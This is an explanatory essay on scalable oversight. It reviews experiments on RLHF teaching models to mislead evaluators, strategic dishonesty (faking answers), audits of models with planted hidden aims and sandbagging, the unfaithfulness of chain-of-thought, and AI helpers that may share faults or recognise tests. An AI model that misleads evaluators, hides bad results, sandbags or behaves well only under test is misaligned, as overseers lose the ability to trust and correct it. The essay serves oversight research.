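*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code and disputes Wen and colleagues' description of their training as standard practice. In the story task, the reward model was not given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The model therefore had little opportunity to become more accurate, but could still become more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

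Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, it learned very little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or repair the other two set-ups. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either.

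The measurements of the evaluators' errors still stand, but they are now poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. The dispute also supports Lang and colleagues' analysis. A reward model that is not given the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, and accuracy improved a great deal when both models were given the full story. Developers can fix this problem by supplying more text, but that won't help an evaluator who can see the whole program and doesn't understand it.

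*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked for a related effect in six publicly available models. It compared versions trained to imitate examples with versions trained on preferences, and counted how often each refused a request, complied with it, or faked an answer. The preference-trained versions faked slightly less often, but the difference could easily have been chance. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and faking an answer is different from defending a wrong one. Still, Lang and colleagues' argument also covers this kind of preference training, so the result suggests that the incentive they describe doesn't always have a visible effect.

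None of these experiments varied the ability of the human evaluators, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters here because an overseer would want to know how quickly her errors grow as the gap between the system's ability and her own widens.

### Audits with a known answer

Overseers can test their methods on a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden aim or habit. Another person or program tries to find out what it is, and the researchers already know the right answer, as in the simulations. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes audits of this kind, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately perform below their ability.

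*AuditBench* (2026) made such tests larger and easier to repeat. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and covers two techniques for instilling the behaviours and two levels of adversarial training. The auditor, also a language model, questions the target over several turns using various tools, then predicts the hidden behaviour. The most successful auditors used black-box tools, which work only with the target's inputs and outputs, along with additional software to support the questioning.

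A weak overseer may be able to expose a system's hidden habit by questioning it in enough varied ways, even if she couldn't have planned as well as it does, provided she recognises the habit when it appears. A harmful aim is harder to expose if it leads to ordinary conduct until some rare opportunity arises, because she has to think of the opportunity and stage it convincingly.

All 56 of these models have something to find, so an auditor's success rate on them also doesn't measure how often it would accuse an innocent model. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of harmful aims and wrongly reports a harmful aim in 20% of harmless models. If 10% of models have a harmful aim, only a third of its accusations are correct.

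Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Other researchers had trained a model to write faulty programs on a secret signal, and a probe detected those programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tested the probe on their own model's faulty programs, whose flaws nobody had planted, it did little better than guessing. This warning holds despite the criticism of their training set-up, because nobody intended the flaws, whether or not the training was realistic.

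### What the system writes about its reasons

A chain of thought can make up for some of the overseer's disadvantage, because checking a stated reason usually takes less skill than discovering it. If the hospital's agent writes that it is moving the patient records because a disk is failing, she can check the disk, although she would never have thought of the plan. She can also notice when the stated reason doesn't justify the action, as the investigators of Mythos 5 did when the model gave poor arguments for thinking its targets were simulated.

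However, the text may not describe what led to the action. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models' accounts of their own reasoning are often misleading. The agent may have moved the records for some other reason and mentioned the failing disk because it was a good excuse. If the disk really is failing, the harmless explanation is more likely, but a capable agent with a harmful aim could have waited for a disk to fail.

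Reasoning doesn't generally seem to make models more dishonest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* compared four models that wrote out their reasoning with four that didn't. The reasoning models faked 3.6% of their answers and the others faked 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the reasoning models, the larger ones appeared to fake answers more often. These figures don't measure whether an overseer could have detected the faking by reading the reasoning.

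The overseer can make the agent's written reasoning less reliable by training on it. If her scores depend partly on the reasoning, it becomes part of the observations she scores, and Lang and colleagues' result applies to it. Training may then favour explanations that make a plan look better than it is, or long ones that reassure her but make the work worse. She can remove this direct pressure by reading the reasoning but scoring only the results. The agent can still learn to hide a bad result, as it did with the error messages, and she has to rely on its reasoning to mention it.

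### Whether internal states need behaviour to give them meaning

Friedman and Duede argue that examining an agent's activations can't replace studying its behaviour, even for an overseer who distrusts both its actions and its words. Researchers who look for beliefs or desires inside a model usually list what such a state should do, then search for an internal pattern that does it. Friedman and Duede think that several different mental states would pass the same test, and that researchers can tell them apart only by studying behaviour across varied situations.

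The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says in court, and both have to fit with the rest of her case, so a probe that found "innocent" encoded in her brain wouldn't show which state she was in. Changing the evidence or the stakes could distinguish them, because a belief should change with the evidence, whereas acceptance depends on what the person is trying to do.

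The distinction between belief and acceptance also bears on Mythos 5. When AISI changed what the model knew about its target, the model attacked no less often. If it represented the target as simulated at all, that representation behaved more like an acceptance that suited the task than like a belief. Without AISI's result, a probe finding that the model encoded its targets as simulated might have suggested an honest mistake.

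Researchers can also find what they expect to find. Friedman and Duede mention studies of a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, in which probes gave very different results depending on whether the researchers labelled the squares black and white or "my turn" and "your turn". Another probe appeared to detect whether a model treated statements as true, but it had learned only from affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Later probes handle many of these problems, though researchers still disagree about whether models have a single internal marker of truth.

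Friedman and Duede compare this with the study of electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Biologists had applied signals to the whole fish and measured its response. They later watched fish catch prey and realised that prey produced narrower signals. When they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, Friedman and Duede recommend varying its training and standing instructions, the prompts it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

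Those who favour internal evidence reply that behaviour is the weaker guide. Friedman and Duede quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, who concede that there is less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but say that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves those goals. This is a particular problem for Friedman and Duede's proposal, because an agent that recognises tests can behave well in every situation they devise. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural methods will have to allow for this.

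The two positions overlap, since Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods and Arghal and colleagues also use behaviour. An overseer who accepts that internal states must get their meaning from behaviour could still establish what an internal pattern means in situations where the agent has no reason to pretend, and then look for that pattern where she suspects the agent does have a reason. In the maze experiments, for instance, researchers could compare the position a probe recovered with the real one. The overseer's conclusion would depend on whether the pattern means the same thing in both kinds of situation. She can't assume that it does, since one probe failed on negated sentences and another failed on unplanted faults.

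The overseer can further test her interpretation of a pattern inside the network by altering it. Suppose she suppresses the pattern she thinks represents the agent's aim of gaining access to the records. If the agent stops looking for ways to reach them but otherwise behaves as before, she has much stronger evidence than a correlation. This test uses the agent's behaviour, as Friedman and Duede would want, but the agent would have to anticipate her alteration to disguise the result. Even with "perfect internal access" to every number in the network, she still has to find out which ones to change.

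### Borrowing ability from other AI systems

If the overseer can't judge the system's work herself, she can ask another AI system to help. Wen and colleagues list the usual methods, in which the helper breaks the task into smaller parts, writes tests for a program, criticises the work or takes part in a debate. In a debate, models argue for different answers in front of a judge, who needs only to recognise which objections have gone unanswered. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies have not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind the overseer most needs help with.

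Some newer work uses AI models as the judges too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward when the feedback comes from AI. That is promising for cases where the judge is weaker than the debaters. But the judge still has to respond to good arguments rather than persuasive ones, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators often confused the two.

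The overseer also has to trust the helper's goals, which she can infer no better than those of the original system. If the helper learned from human approval, it may have learned to write criticism that only sounds careful. It may also share the faults it is looking for. The Hugging Face investigators took this risk when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that included some from its own copies.

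Adding more helpers solves this only if they fail independently. If two helpers each miss a harmful plan 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes. In the second case, the overseer may also take their agreement as confirmation. Helpers from different developers, or helpers rewarded for exposing each other's errors, should fail together less often, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

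*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes another proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model by scoring its work and then use its help to evaluate the next generation of models. Each stage requires only a modest difference in ability between the helper and the system it judges. However, an undetected harmful aim at one stage could influence the judgments at every later stage.

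The overseer can check a helper on problems whose answers she already knows. A helper that has found every planted fault in a hundred programs deserves more confidence than one she has never tested. But she wants its help with programs that neither she nor anyone she trusts can judge. Its test results may not carry over to those programs, because it may be less capable on harder problems or may recognise the easy ones as tests.
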